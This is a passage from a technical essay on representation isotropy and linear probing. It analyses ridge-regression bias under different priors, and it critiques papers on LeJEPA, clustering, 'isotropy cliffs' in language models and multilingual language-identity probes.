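which is positive for every $\mu \ge 0$ when $\lambda > 0$, so $g$ is strictly convex. By Jensen's inequality,

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_i g(\mu_i) \ge g(\bar{\mu}) ,$$

with equality only if every eigenvalue is $\bar{\mu}$. For a fixed total variance, the average squared bias in the weights is therefore smallest when the representation is isotropic.

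The theorem leaves out the other part of the weight error, the noise in the fitted weights. Batra and colleagues set it aside because it depends on label noise, which differs between datasets. Including it does not always preserve the result. The noise in one weight is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\,\frac{\mu_i}{(\mu_i + \lambda)^2} ,$$

which curves downwards when $\mu_i < 2\lambda$, so in that range equal eigenvalues make the total noise as large as possible.

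The published proof covers only the bias, but the theorem also holds for bias and noise together if the penalty is well chosen. Let $a = R^2/d$ be the prior variance of each weight. The best penalty is $\lambda = \sigma^2/(Na)$, which makes the bias and noise for one direction add up to $a\lambda/(\mu_i + \lambda)$. This sum is convex in $\mu_i$, so isotropy minimises the whole expected weight error.

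### From weights to predictions

The more serious problem is the use of weight error as the measure of quality. Prediction error multiplies each squared weight error by the direction's variance, so the part due to bias is

$$\sum_i \mu_i \left(\frac{\lambda}{\mu_i + \lambda}\right)^2 \mathbb{E}[w_{*i}^2] .$$

Neither paper works out what this implies. The calculation here does so for two directions with a total variance of 2 and $\lambda = 1$, and the result depends on the coordinates in which the prior is spherical.

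In the raw coordinates, each weight has the same prior variance whatever the spectrum. Setting that variance to 1 gives

$$\sum_i \frac{\mu_i \lambda^2}{(\mu_i + \lambda)^2} .$$

For eigenvalues of 1 and 1, this is 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.50. For 1.5 and 0.5, it is 1.5/6.25 + 0.5/2.25 = 0.46.

In the whitened coordinates, the prior instead treats directions as equal after each has been rescaled to variance 1. If $v_i$ is the weight on the rescaled coordinate, the weight on the original one is $w_{*i} = v_i/\sqrt{\mu_i}$. Its prior variance is $1/\mu_i$, which cancels the $\mu_i$ in front:

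$$\sum_i \frac{\lambda^2}{(\mu_i + \lambda)^2} .$$

For eigenvalues of 1.5 and 0.5, this is 1/6.25 + 1/2.25 = 0.60.

The next table extends both calculations to a third spectrum. The last two columns add label noise, with $\sigma^2/N = 1$, and use the best single $\lambda$ for each spectrum. The expected variance of the noise-free labels is 2 for every spectrum, so no task is easier merely because its labels vary less. For (2, 0), the whitened values are limits as the second eigenvalue approaches zero.

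| Eigenvalues | Bias, raw prior | Bias, whitened prior | Bias and noise, raw prior | Bias and noise, whitened prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5, 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 1.07 |
| 2, 0 | 0.22 | 1.11 | 0.67 | 1.50 |

Isotropy has the highest error of the three under the raw prior and the lowest under the whitened one, even with the best penalty $\lambda$. Under the raw prior, each direction's prediction error at the best $\lambda$ is proportional to $\mu_i/(\mu_i + \lambda)$. This function is concave in $\mu_i$, so equal eigenvalues give the largest total error. Under the whitened prior, the best fractional shrinkage is the same in every direction, and a single penalty shrinks all directions by the same fraction only if the eigenvalues are equal.

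Batra and colleagues minimise the same formula as the one for bias under the whitened prior, apart from the constant $R^2/d$. Their theorem therefore holds for prediction error under the whitened prior, but its conclusion can reverse under the prior they assume.

It doesn't always reverse, because bias under the raw prior also depends on the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the bias is 0.017 for (1, 1), 0.020 for (1.5, 0.5) and 0.005 for (2, 0), so mild anisotropy is worse than isotropy and extreme anisotropy is better than both.

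The principle of maximum entropy can't settle which prior to use, because a prior that expresses ignorance about the weights in one coordinate system doesn't do so in another. With eigenvalues of 1.5 and 0.5, for example, the raw prior implies that the first direction accounts for three times as much of the label variance as the second. A language model's behaviour doesn't single out the raw coordinates of its final layer either, since Lee and Kondor showed that many linearly related versions of that layer produce the same outputs.

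Classification accuracy is a third criterion, and it can rank representations differently from squared error. Suppose the vectors are Gaussian, the true weights are (1, 1), and the label is the sign of the noise-free score. With unlimited data and $\lambda = 1$, ridge regression on that score halves both weights in the isotropic case. The prediction bias is 0.50, but accuracy is 100% because halving both weights doesn't change the sign of any prediction. With covariance eigenvalues of 1.5 and 0.5, the fitted weights are 0.60 and 0.33. The bias is lower, at 0.46, but accuracy falls to about 93% because the unequal shrinkage rotates the decision boundary.

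This is the best case for isotropy, because uniform shrinkage never rotates the boundary. In Balestriero and LeCun's simulations, the fitted weights pointed in exactly the true direction only for isotropic data. But the rotation matters only when the penalty is large relative to the variance along the directions that the label depends on. In the same example, $\lambda = 0.01$ lowers accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points.

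### An optimum is not a ranking

Even where the theorems apply, they identify the best spectrum but don't rank the others, so an isotropy score could increase while the error it is supposed to predict also increases.

The two hypothetical spectra from the comparison of measures have very different IsoScores but give unpenalised weights the same total variance, after adjusting for the spectra's different total variances. Spectrum A has one eigenvalue of 1000 and 767 of 1, with an IsoScore of 0.003. Spectrum B has 767 eigenvalues of 1 and one of 0.001, with an IsoScore of 0.999. By the second lemma, the adjusted variance of the weights is 2.3 times the isotropic value for both spectra, because it depends on the average of $\mu$ times the average of $1/\mu$, and B's eigenvalues are the reciprocals of A's.

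The bias in the theorem of Batra and colleagues can even put the two in the opposite order. After rescaling both spectra to an average eigenvalue of 1, the average squared bias relative to an isotropic representation is:

| Penalty | Spectrum A (IsoScore 0.003) | Spectrum B (IsoScore 0.999) |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 1.9 times | 1.003 times |
| λ = 0.001 | 5.3 times | 327 times |

With the weaker penalty, the nearly isotropic spectrum has about 60 times as much bias as the very anisotropic one, almost all of it from a single tiny eigenvalue. All of these biases are small in absolute terms when $\lambda$ is 0.001. Scores based on the participation ratio (PR) are a better guide when every eigenvalue is close to the average. A second-order expansion of $g$ shows that the extra bias is then roughly proportional to the variance of the eigenvalues, which also determines PR.

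Batra and colleagues use the theorem to justify preferring isotropic layers when they choose which ones to give a classifier. That use departs from the theorem in several ways:

- The theorem fixes the total variance, but layers differ in total variance, and their score ignores it.
- Their analysis concerns what remains of a layer after they remove the part that the already selected layers explain. Their algorithm computes isotropy on the full layer.
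- Their ridge penalty is 0.001 on a summed loss. With 512 calibration examples, that is $\lambda \approx 0.000002$ in the per-example convention used here, so the bias is negligible except along directions with almost no variance.

The paper's main text also describes the result as a guarantee about worst-case error in the weights, but the theorem is about the average bias over tasks. The theorem probably doesn't explain any improvement in accuracy from choosing isotropic layers.

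### Labels that follow the strong directions

A prior over tasks substitutes for knowledge about them. When the labels are available, the relevant quantity is how much of their variance lies along each principal direction. Kernel regression theory addresses this directly.

Kernel regression predicts from similarities between examples. With the dot product as the similarity, kernel regression is the same as ridge regression on the vectors, and for centred data its eigenmodes correspond to the principal directions. *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2020) describes a task by its cumulative power distribution, the share of the target's variance in the top one, two, three or more eigenmodes. For a linear target, the variance in mode $i$ is $\mu_i w_{*i}^2$. The paper proves that a target with a higher cumulative share than another has a lower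 normalised generalisation error for every number of training examples, so tasks concentrated in the top modes need fewer examples.

This theorem holds the kernel and the data distribution fixed and compares tasks, so it doesn't by itself show that an anisotropic representation beats an isotropic one. The earlier example can supply the missing comparison. With $\lambda = 1$, ridge loses to bias 25% of the label variance along a direction with variance 1, 16% along one with variance 1.5 and 44% along one with variance 0.5. If a share $q$ of the label variance lies along the stronger direction, the anisotropic representation has less bias when

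$$0.16\,q + 0.44\,(1 - q) < 0.25 ,$$

which requires $q$ to be above about 68%. The raw prior puts 75% of the expected label variance along that direction and the whitened prior puts 50%, which explains why they disagree about this spectrum.

Anisotropy can therefore help by weakening the penalty along the directions that the labels mostly follow. In the earlier example where the label lay along a direction with variance 0.001, $q$ was zero and the penalty kept the probe from detecting a signal that was fully present.

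A researcher can also change the penalty instead of the representation. *On the Optimal Weighted $\ell_2$ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (2020) studies penalties that can differ across directions, in the setting where there are more dimensions than training examples. In two of its constructed cases, the best penalty within the class it considers does differ across directions, in a way that depends on the covariance of the data.

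A simpler calculation shows why, assuming there are enough examples to treat the principal directions separately. The best penalty for a direction is $\sigma^2/N$ divided by the prior variance of its weight. Under the raw prior, this penalty is the same in every direction, which is ordinary ridge regression. Under the whitened prior, it is proportional to $\mu_i$, which is equivalent to whitening the vectors and then using ordinary ridge regression. Estimating $\Sigma$ takes no labels, so someone who believes the whitened prior can often get the benefit of isotropy while fitting the probe, as long as the encoder has kept the information.

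### The reply from Das and Chaudhari

Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, object to both the argument and the method. They point out that the case for isotropy holds only for the worst task, and that natural tasks have structure which can favour anisotropic vectors. They cite earlier work on perception for the second point, but do not test it by comparing encoders that differ only in their spectra.

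Their evidence on whether LeJEPA reaches its target is stronger. Its regulariser, called SIGReg, projects a batch of vectors onto random directions and compares each projection with a standard Gaussian. Das and Chaudhari show that this test is weak, because a random direction mixes strong and weak principal directions. For Gaussian vectors with an average eigenvalue of 1, the variance along a random direction has mean 1 and standard deviation

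$$\sqrt{\frac{2(d/\mathrm{PR} - 1)}{d + 2}} .$$

With $d = 64$ and a participation ratio (PR) of 48, the variance along random directions has a standard deviation of 0.10 relative to its mean. In a batch of 256, sampling noise alone produces a standard deviation of 0.09 for isotropic data, so data with this PR are hard to tell apart from isotropic data. Larger batches make the difference easier to detect, but projecting onto more directions doesn't.

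To show how badly the test can fail, they adjusted batches of 256 vectors to minimise SIGReg while confining them to a subspace. At the 5% significance level, the test accepted every batch that occupied 48 of the 64 dimensions and 90% of those that occupied only 32.

They found the same weakness in training. They trained an encoder with SIGReg on Tiny-ImageNet-200, a set of small images in 200 classes, and measured PR on the vectors of 10,000 validation images. PR was 22.6 out of 64 after 40 epochs (passes through the training data) and about 40 after 200, equivalent to IsoScores of 0.34 and 0.62. The low PR can't be due to having too few images, since 10,000 samples from an isotropic Gaussian would have a PR of about 63.6. An encoder trained towards isotropy can therefore remain clearly anisotropic, although this one was becoming more isotropic with training.

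Missing a target doesn't make the target wrong. For that, Das and Chaudhari turn to the other term in the loss, which pulls together the vectors for different views of an image. Let $\rho_i$ be the length of image $i$'s vectors and $D_i$ the disagreement between the directions of its views. If all views of an image have vectors of the same length, this term is proportional to

$$\sum_i \rho_i^2 D_i .$$

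Suppose two images have disagreements of 1 and 4, and their vectors can have lengths 1 and 2. If the image with more disagreement gets the longer vector, the sum of disagreement times squared length is 1 × 1 + 4 × 4 = 17. Swapping the lengths reduces it to 4 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 8. The loss is therefore lower when ambiguous images, whose views tend to disagree, have short vectors. These images also tend to lie in particular directions, between classes, so length depends on direction. In an isotropic Gaussian, length and direction are independent, so the two terms of the loss conflict.

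Das and Chaudhari propose a regulariser that controls the distributions of vector lengths and directions separately, without making length and direction independent. They prove that if both distributions match those of an isotropic Gaussian, every eigenvalue of the uncentred covariance lies within $2/\sqrt{d}$ of 1. At $d = 256$, the eigenvalues are between 0.88 and 1.12. The vectors then have nearly equal variance in every direction, even if they are far from Gaussian, so the paper's argument is not an objection to equal variances, despite its title.

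Their measurements agree. In the Tiny-ImageNet experiment, the first version of their regulariser kept PR between 49 and 53 from epoch 40 onwards, well above SIGReg's values. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of a standard image collection, linear probes on 256-dimensional encoders reached the following average accuracies over three runs:

| Regulariser | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| SIGReg | 78.92% |
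| Separate control of length and direction, plus independence | 79.98% |
| Separate control of length and direction only | 81.00% |

Dropping the independence requirement raised accuracy by about one point, which supports the case against a strictly Gaussian target. The regulariser that did best here also had the higher PR in the other experiment, so the results give no reason to prefer unequal variances. They are also only weak evidence for equal variances, because the regularisers differ in more than the spectra they produce, and PR and accuracy come from different datasets and vector sizes.

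## Whether isotropy conflicts with class separation

Balestriero and LeCun treat isotropy as the best preparation for unknown tasks, but work on text clustering had already suggested otherwise. Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023), in *Is anisotropy truly harmful?*, examined how isotropy relates to the quality of text clusters. Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, say the paper found that high anisotropy produces good clusters. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, say only that it found raising isotropy doesn't necessarily improve clustering.

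Mickus and colleagues argue that no set of vectors can be isotropic and also contain well-defined clusters, and that a linear classifier needs such clusters. If both claims were true, isotropy would be bad for probing. The first claim is roughly right when there are few classes and many dimensions, but the second is wrong because a linear probe can separate classes that don't form clusters.

### The argument from distances

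The silhouette score measures how well labelled points cluster. For each point, let $a$ be its average distance to the other points in its class and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other class. The point's score is

$$\frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)} ,$$

which approaches 1 for tight, distant classes and is near 0 when classes overlap. A high score therefore needs short distances within classes and long distances between them.

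Mickus and colleagues argue that maximising isotropy pushes all pairs of points apart, including pairs with the same label. IsoScore, a measure of isotropy, rises with the cosine of the angle between the list of eigenvalues and a list of ones. The numerator of that cosine is the sum of the eigenvalues, which is proportional to the sum of squared distances between all pairs of points. They conclude that isotropy and class separation are compatible only if no two points share a label.

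Their argument about classifiers starts from the score that a linear classifier gives a vector $x$ for a class with weight vector $w$:

$$x^\top w = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|x\|^2 + \|w\|^2 - \|x - w\|^2\right) .$$

For fixed lengths, the score is highest when $x$ is closest to $w$. They infer that the best layout puts all the vectors of a class at a single point. This clustering supposedly rules out isotropy.

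### A test on freely trained vectors

To test this, Mickus and colleagues took sentence vectors from SBERT, a family of models for comparing sentences, and word vectors from word2vec. They trained the vectors themselves together with a linear classifier for 1000 updates, without changing the models that had produced them. In the sentiment task, each of the 10,662 texts had its own 384 adjustable numbers, so training could move any text's vector almost anywhere.

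In all four tasks, the silhouette score rose while IsoScore fell. The correlations between the two scores over training were:

| Task | Starting vectors | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentiment | SBERT | −0.81 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | SBERT | −0.88 |
| Part of speech | word2vec | −0.95 |
| Broad word meaning | word2vec | −0.98 |

They repeated the test on eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, with three SBERT models and 250 updates. The correlations were between −0.84 and −0.94.

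These correlations are less impressive than they look because they were measured over the course of training runs, and any two quantities that move steadily in opposite directions have a strong negative correlation, whatever the reason. Mickus and colleagues also used no held-out data, because they wanted to observe optimisation rather than generalisation.

The training method itself explains the fall in IsoScore. For cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, the gradient for a vector $x$ is

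$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = \sum_k (p_k - y_k)\, w_k ,$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. With two classes, this is always a multiple of $w_1 - w_2$. At each step, plain gradient descent therefore moves every vector along one direction and leaves the other 383 alone. (Mickus and colleagues used Adam, which rescales each coordinate's update, so this is only approximately true of their runs.) The loss keeps falling as the scores grow, so training keeps stretching the cloud after the classes are already separate.

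*An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2021) analyses nearly the same set-up, with classes of equal size and gradient descent in very small steps. Once the classifier labels every training vector correctly, the vectors and weights grow without limit. In the only stable outcome, each class shrinks to a point relative to the size of the whole cloud, and these points are equally far apart.

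In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) had already observed this pattern in the last layer of image classifiers. They trained three kinds of network on seven datasets well past the point of near-perfect training accuracy, and named the pattern neural collapse. So the experiment of Mickus and colleagues is good evidence of how classification training changes vectors. But a probe does not move the vectors, so it only needs them to be arranged so that it can separate the classes.

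### Where the argument fails

With its denominator included, the cosine in the isotropy argument is

$$\frac{\sum_i \mu_i}{\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{\sum_i \mu_i^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{PR}}{d}} .$$

Mickus and colleagues drop the denominator, as they acknowledge in their limitations section. This leaves the total variance, which measures the size of the cloud rather than its shape. By that measure, the very anisotropic spectrum A from the comparison of measures (total variance 1767) would count as more isotropic than the almost perfectly isotropic spectrum B (767).

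Their treatment of clustering has a similar problem. They replace the silhouette score with a simpler sum: all squared distances between points of different classes, minus all squared distances between points of the same class. To see what this rewards, split the covariance as Papyan and colleagues do:

$$\Sigma = \Sigma_B + \Sigma_W .$$

$\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means and $\Sigma_W$ is the average covariance within classes. For $C$ classes of equal size, the simplified sum works out as

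$$2N^2\left[\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_B + \left(1 - \tfrac{2}{C}\right)\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_W\right] ,$$

where $\mathrm{tr}$ adds up the variances in all directions. With two classes, the spread within them cancels out, and with more than two, the sum increases with it. The simplification has lost the penalty on loose clusters. The silhouette score itself keeps that penalty because it averages the distances within each class.

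Isotropy requires only that $\Sigma_B + \Sigma_W = cI$, and several simple clouds satisfy this while keeping their classes apart.

Suppose three classes of equal size sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), with as many identical points per class as desired. The variance is 0.5 in every direction, so IsoScore is 1. The silhouette score is also 1, and a linear classifier separates the classes perfectly. The same construction works in $d$ dimensions with $d + 1$ classes at the corners of a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional version of the triangle. These examples contradict the claim that isotropy and class separation are compatible only when no two points share a label.

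Suppose two classes of equal size in 768 dimensions differ only on the first axis. The variance on that axis is 0.99 between classes and 0.01 within them, for a total of 1, and the variance on every other axis is also 1, so IsoScore is again 1. The class means are almost ten standard deviations from the boundary midway between them, so a probe with enough training examples is almost never wrong. But the silhouette score is only about 0.001, because the 767 irrelevant axes account for almost all of the distance between points.

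The one-axis example also shows why a linear classifier does not need clusters. Cross-entropy depends on a vector only through its class scores, so two vectors with the same scores have the same loss, however far apart they are in directions perpendicular to the weights. Mickus and colleagues say they have not formally proved that the best layout for a classifier is also the best for clustering.

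Part of the disagreement comes from the definition of isotropy. Mickus and colleagues introduce it as every direction being equally probable, which is a stronger condition than IsoScore measures. Das and Chaudhari show that an isotropic Gaussian meets this condition because its directions are spread uniformly over a sphere. The triangle doesn't meet it because its points lie in only three directions, and no set of a few tight clusters can. But a linear probe can still separate classes when the stronger condition holds. If the label is the sign of the first coordinate of a standard Gaussian, the data is isotropic by both definitions and has no clusters, yet a linear rule classifies every point correctly.

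More generally, whitening makes any full-rank cloud of points isotropic without changing whether its classes are linearly separable. Even the weaker claim by Bernas and colleagues, "not always compatible", is therefore too strong for linear separability.

### Few classes in many dimensions

A real conflict remains between isotropy and tight clusters. The means of $C$ classes span at most $C - 1$ directions after centring. If every class collapses to its mean, the cloud has no variance in any other direction, so PR is at most $C - 1$ and

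$$\mathrm{IsoScore} \le \frac{C - 2}{d - 1} .$$

The IsoScore limit is 0 for two classes and 0.01 for ten classes in 768 dimensions. Classes of equal size at the corners of a regular simplex reach this limit because their variance is equal in all $C - 1$ directions. Neural collapse is therefore the most isotropic layout that fully collapsed classes can have, even though its IsoScore is close to 0 when there are few classes.

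The limit also works in reverse. If a cloud has variance 1 in every direction, its class means can account for at most $C - 1$ of the total variance of $d$. For two classes in 768 dimensions, that is 0.26% if each of two directions could contribute, but two means span only one direction, so the true maximum is 0.13%. The rest must lie within the classes. With equal classes, the average squared distance is then at least $2(d - C + 1)$ within a class and at most about $2(d + 1)$ to the nearest other class, so the best silhouette score is roughly

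$$1 - \sqrt{1 - \frac{C}{d + 1}} .$$

The following values for $d = 768$ come from these two formulas.

| Classes | Highest IsoScore if classes collapse to points | Highest silhouette score if the cloud is isotropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 500 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| 769 | 1 | 1 |

Most probing tasks have between two and a few dozen classes, so they fall in the upper rows, where Mickus and colleagues are right that well-defined clusters imply anisotropy. But anisotropy doesn't imply well-defined clusters. A single Gaussian stretched along one axis is very anisotropic but has no clusters, and a dominant direction that separates starting tokens from other tokens is unrelated to most labels.

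Moving the two class means further apart in the one-axis example reproduces the pattern in their experiment. Increasing the between-class variance from 0.99 to 1150 raises the silhouette score from 0.001 to 0.5 and lowers IsoScore from 1 to 0.002. The best linear probe was already almost perfect, so it can barely improve.

Methods that rely on distances in the full space can gain much more from lower isotropy. Clustering algorithms and nearest-neighbour classifiers would do poorly on the isotropic version of the example and well on the stretched one, which fits the results on text clustering. Tsukagoshi and Sasano also describe a trade-off in which classification and clustering work better with less isotropy, while retrieval and judgements of sentence similarity work better with more. They suggest that recent embedding models vary the isotropy of their vectors to suit the task. But the distance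 argument gives no reason to expect a trained linear probe to classify better with less isotropy.

Batra and colleagues claim that strong anisotropy often accompanies poor class geometry. Their layer-selection method gives higher scores to layers whose class means form large triangles and lower scores to those whose means fall nearly on a line. This seems to contradict the earlier claim, but the two concern different parts of the covariance. Shrinking the spread within classes usually lowers isotropy when there are few classes, whereas spreading the class means over more directions raises it. For example, four classes of equal size, each collapsed to a point, have a PR of 1 if the points lie on a line and 3 if they form a regular simplex. A linear rule can more easily separate any one class from the other three in the simplex.

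With more than $d + 1$ classes, collapse no longer forces any direction to be empty. *A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon* (2023) describes a generalisation for this case, in which the classes spread evenly over a sphere. Language models usually fall in this case during training, since they predict the next token from a vocabulary typically much larger than $d$. The limit for few classes therefore can't explain why their hidden states are anisotropic in general. It becomes relevant when a prompt restricts the answer to a few options.

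### Isotropy cliffs

*Isotropy Cliffs* (August 2026) examines that situation in multiple-choice questions. It covers five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and four sets of questions: ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA on elementary science, Head-QA on healthcare, and the harder MMLU-Pro. Each model received the questions in four prompt formats, with zero, two or four worked examples. The study used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and counted an answer as correct if the model gave the right letter the highest probability of the options.

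Averaged over these conditions, IsoScore rises through the early layers, peaks in the middle or later ones and then drops abruptly from one layer to the next. This drop, the isotropy cliff, comes at the same depth in a given model whatever the prompt. Between the same two layers, hidden states begin to cluster by correct answer. On ARC-Easy, with one prompt format and four examples, silhouette scores were between −0.02 and 0.04 before the cliff and between 0.07 and 0.27 after it.

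The next table gives the main results. It reports Spearman (rank) correlations between the change in log IsoScore at the cliff and the model's accuracy, so a negative value means that steeper drops went with higher accuracy. The last column shows OpenBookQA accuracy before and after removing the top ten principal components just after the cliff.

| Model | Layers at the cliff | Variance in top ten directions | Correlation with accuracy | Accuracy before and after removal |
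|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26 to 27 | 57% to 73% | −0.78 | 78.9% to 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 23 to 24 | 38% to 63% | −0.90 | 85.6% to 82.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 to 17 | 33% to 43% | −0.82 | 71.6% to 45.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 to 15 | 39% to 50% | −0.92 | 58.5% to 43.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 18 to 19 | 40% to 45% | −0.92 | 69.4% to 35.4% |

Across all models, the correlation was −0.84. The change in intrinsic dimension, a measure based on distances between nearest neighbours, had a correlation with accuracy of only 0.03.

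Differences between the question sets produce some of this correlation. On MMLU-Pro, where accuracy was lowest, IsoScore rose or stayed level at the supposed cliff in 57 of the 60 combinations of model, format and number of examples. On ARC-Easy, where accuracy was highest, IsoScore nearly always fell at that point. Pooling an easy set that has a cliff with a hard set that lacks one gives a strong correlation even if steepness is unrelated to accuracy within each set. On OpenBookQA alone, the rank correlation across each model's 12 published results is −0.81 for Llama-3.2-3B but about 0 for Qwen3-8B, whose accuracy varied too little (80% to 86%) to leave much to predict.

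The intervention removed principal components, as Mu and Viswanath had done with word vectors. *Isotropy Cliffs* estimated the components from 4,000 OpenBookQA questions and tested the models on 1,000 others. Removing ten components at the layer just after the cliff lowered accuracy by 15 to 38 percentage points in four of the five models. Doing the same at each of the three preceding layers lowered it by at most 7 points in Mistral-7B and about 2 in the other models. The paper concludes that the drop in isotropy is causally relevant to performance.

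A simpler explanation is that the intervention removed the information that identifies the answer. The means of four answer classes span only three directions, and once the classes form distinct clusters, those directions are likely to be among the top ten components. After the removal, the accuracy of answers decoded directly from that layer fell to between 26% and 30%, about where it had been before the cliff. In Mistral-7B, removing ten components one layer earlier raised average IsoScore by more than half as much but reduced accuracy by only a fifth as much. This suggests that the loss of accuracy depended more on what the components encoded than on the isotropy score.

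A better test would shrink the ten directions instead of deleting them. This would raise isotropy and keep the information, although it would still change the input to later layers. The study also lacks a control that removes ten other directions at the same layer. The Qwen3-8B results also make the study harder to interpret, because the model's clusters disappeared after the removal but formed again about five layers later, and its final accuracy fell by only 3 points.

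### Answer accuracy and probe accuracy

*Isotropy Cliffs* does not train a linear probe, and Liang and colleagues' results on sketches showed that a model's answer accuracy is a poor substitute for probe accuracy.

The study's measurements within layers have the same limitation. Nearest-neighbour and silhouette scores depend on distances over all directions, so they can be near zero when a linear probe would be almost perfect, as in the one-axis example. Decoding answers directly from an intermediate layer also differs from probing, because it doesn't fit a new classifier with labels from that layer. Low values before the cliff therefore show that the answer was not yet a dominant feature of the hidden state, but a probe might still recover it there.

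The clusters also match the model's chosen answer more closely than the correct one. Just after the cliff in Qwen3-8B, clusters found without labels scored 0.94 for agreement with the model's final answers and 0.65 for agreement with the correct answers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The other four models also showed higher agreement with their final answers. A cluster of "B" answers therefore includes questions the model will get wrong, so comparing clusters with the correct answers partly measures the model's accuracy.

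The sharp drop in IsoScore should make it easier to fit a probe that predicts the model's answer, because the directions that encode the answer gain variance and a ridge penalty suppresses them less. The same drop could make it harder to fit a probe for the topic of the question. If variance along the topic directions stays the same while variance along the answer directions grows, the topic accounts for a smaller share of the total variance, and a penalty scaled to that total will suppress it more.

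## Where the information a probe reads lies in the spectrum

A direction's variance and its usefulness for a label are separate quantities. For regression the separation is exact. Let $r_i$ be the correlation between the label and the coordinates along principal direction $i$. These coordinates are uncorrelated with one another, so the share of the label's variance that the best linear probe explains is

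$$R^2 = \sum_i r_i^2 .$$

The eigenvalues do not appear in this sum, because rescaling a coordinate leaves its correlation with the label as it was.

A researcher can find out where the information lies by training one probe on the top $k$ principal coordinates, one on the remaining $d - k$, and one on the full vector. For regression with plenty of data, the first two values of $R^2$ add up to the third. Classification accuracies do not add up this way. Suppose two classes are equally common and Gaussian, and two uncorrelated coordinates each explain half of the label's variance. A probe on either coordinate alone is right 84% of the time, and a probe on both is always right. A low score on the remaining $d - k$ coordinates is also ambiguous, because a ridge penalty suppresses these low-variance directions even if they carry information.

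### Language identity outside the dominant directions

Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, ran this test on 21 models with 125 million to 14 billion parameters, from five families: BLOOM, XGLM, Qwen3, SmolLM3 and the mostly English OPT. The probes had to identify which of ten languages a text was in. The texts came from FLORES-200, a collection of parallel translations with 1,012 sentences per language, so the probes could not use differences in topic to identify the language. At each layer, the top subspace consisted of the principal components that together held 98% of the variance, with a minimum of two components.

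The next table gives the number of components at the layer where each model's languages appeared to overlap most, and the probe results for the middle layers. Chance accuracy is 10%.

| Models | Hidden size | Components for 98% of variance | Accuracy on top subspace | Accuracy on remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 1.1B to 7.1B | 1,536 to 4,096 | 2 | About chance | 96–99% |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | 1,024 to 5,120 | 2 | About chance | 96–99% |
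| SmolLM3-3B | 2,048 | 2 | About chance | 96–99% |
| OPT, 125M to 6.7B | 768 to 4,096 | 464 to 3,477 | Close to full vector | Low |
| XGLM, 564M to 7.5B | 1,024 to 4,096 | 699 to 3,306 | Close to full vector | Low |

The full-vector probe scored at least 96% at every layer of every model. Accuracy on the top subspace was at chance from layer 7 to layer 19 in BLOOM-7.1B and from layer 1 to layer 28 in SmolLM3. The smallest BLOOM model, with 560 million parameters, needed 20 components, and accuracy on its top subspace never fell below 77%.

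In one layer of Qwen3-8B, two directions hold 98% of the variance, so the participation ratio is at most 2.1 and IsoScore is at most 0.0003. A linear probe on that layer still identifies the language almost perfectly. Average cosine similarity is again a poor indicator of the spectrum. It is 0.99 in both Qwen3-8B and OPT-6.7B, but OPT-6.7B needs 3,477 directions to reach 98% of the variance.

Two features of the design limit the comparison between families. The top subspace has two dimensions in some models and thousands in others, so the remainder is nearly the whole space in Qwen3-8B but only 619 dimensions in OPT-6.7B. A fairer test would also have probed a fixed number of components in every model, or compared the top two with the next two. The probes also used a penalty on unstandardised coordinates, and the paper's description of the set-up omits the penalty's strength. This penalty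 could explain some of the low scores on the remainder in OPT and XGLM, but it cannot explain why probes in the other families scored well on the remainder despite its low variance.

The probes in Holmström and colleagues' study do not show that language identity moved to the weaker directions, although the researchers describe it as "relocated" there. The information could have stayed where it was while one or two unrelated directions grew until they held nearly all the variance. Massive activations at starting tokens would have this effect, since sentences in every language have a first token, but the researchers did not test for them.

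The practical problem was with a score called λ (unrelated to the ridge penalty), which Shani and Basirat had proposed to measure how far a model's languages share one representation. To compute it, one fits a Gaussian to each language within the top subspace, here a plane. λ is the fraction of tokens that are more probable under another language's Gaussian than under their own. If the plane contains no information about language, a token should be most probable under its own language's Gaussian about one time in ten, which gives a λ of about 0.9. Qwen3-8B scored 0.90 and SmolLM3 scored 0.89, which is what one would expect without language information, even though these scores look like nearly complete sharing.

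XGLM-4.5B had a λ of 0.03, about the same as OPT. But after fine-tuning on English examples alone, its average score on tasks in other languages was 0.55, close to BLOOM-7.1B's 0.60 and well above OPT-6.7B's 0.41. Across the 21 models, a score based on nearest neighbours in the full space had a rank correlation of 0.90 with this transfer between languages, against 0.52 for λ. Qwen3 and SmolLM3 transferred best, so their extreme anisotropy distorted λ without visibly harming the models.

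### Labels in dominant directions and in small subspaces

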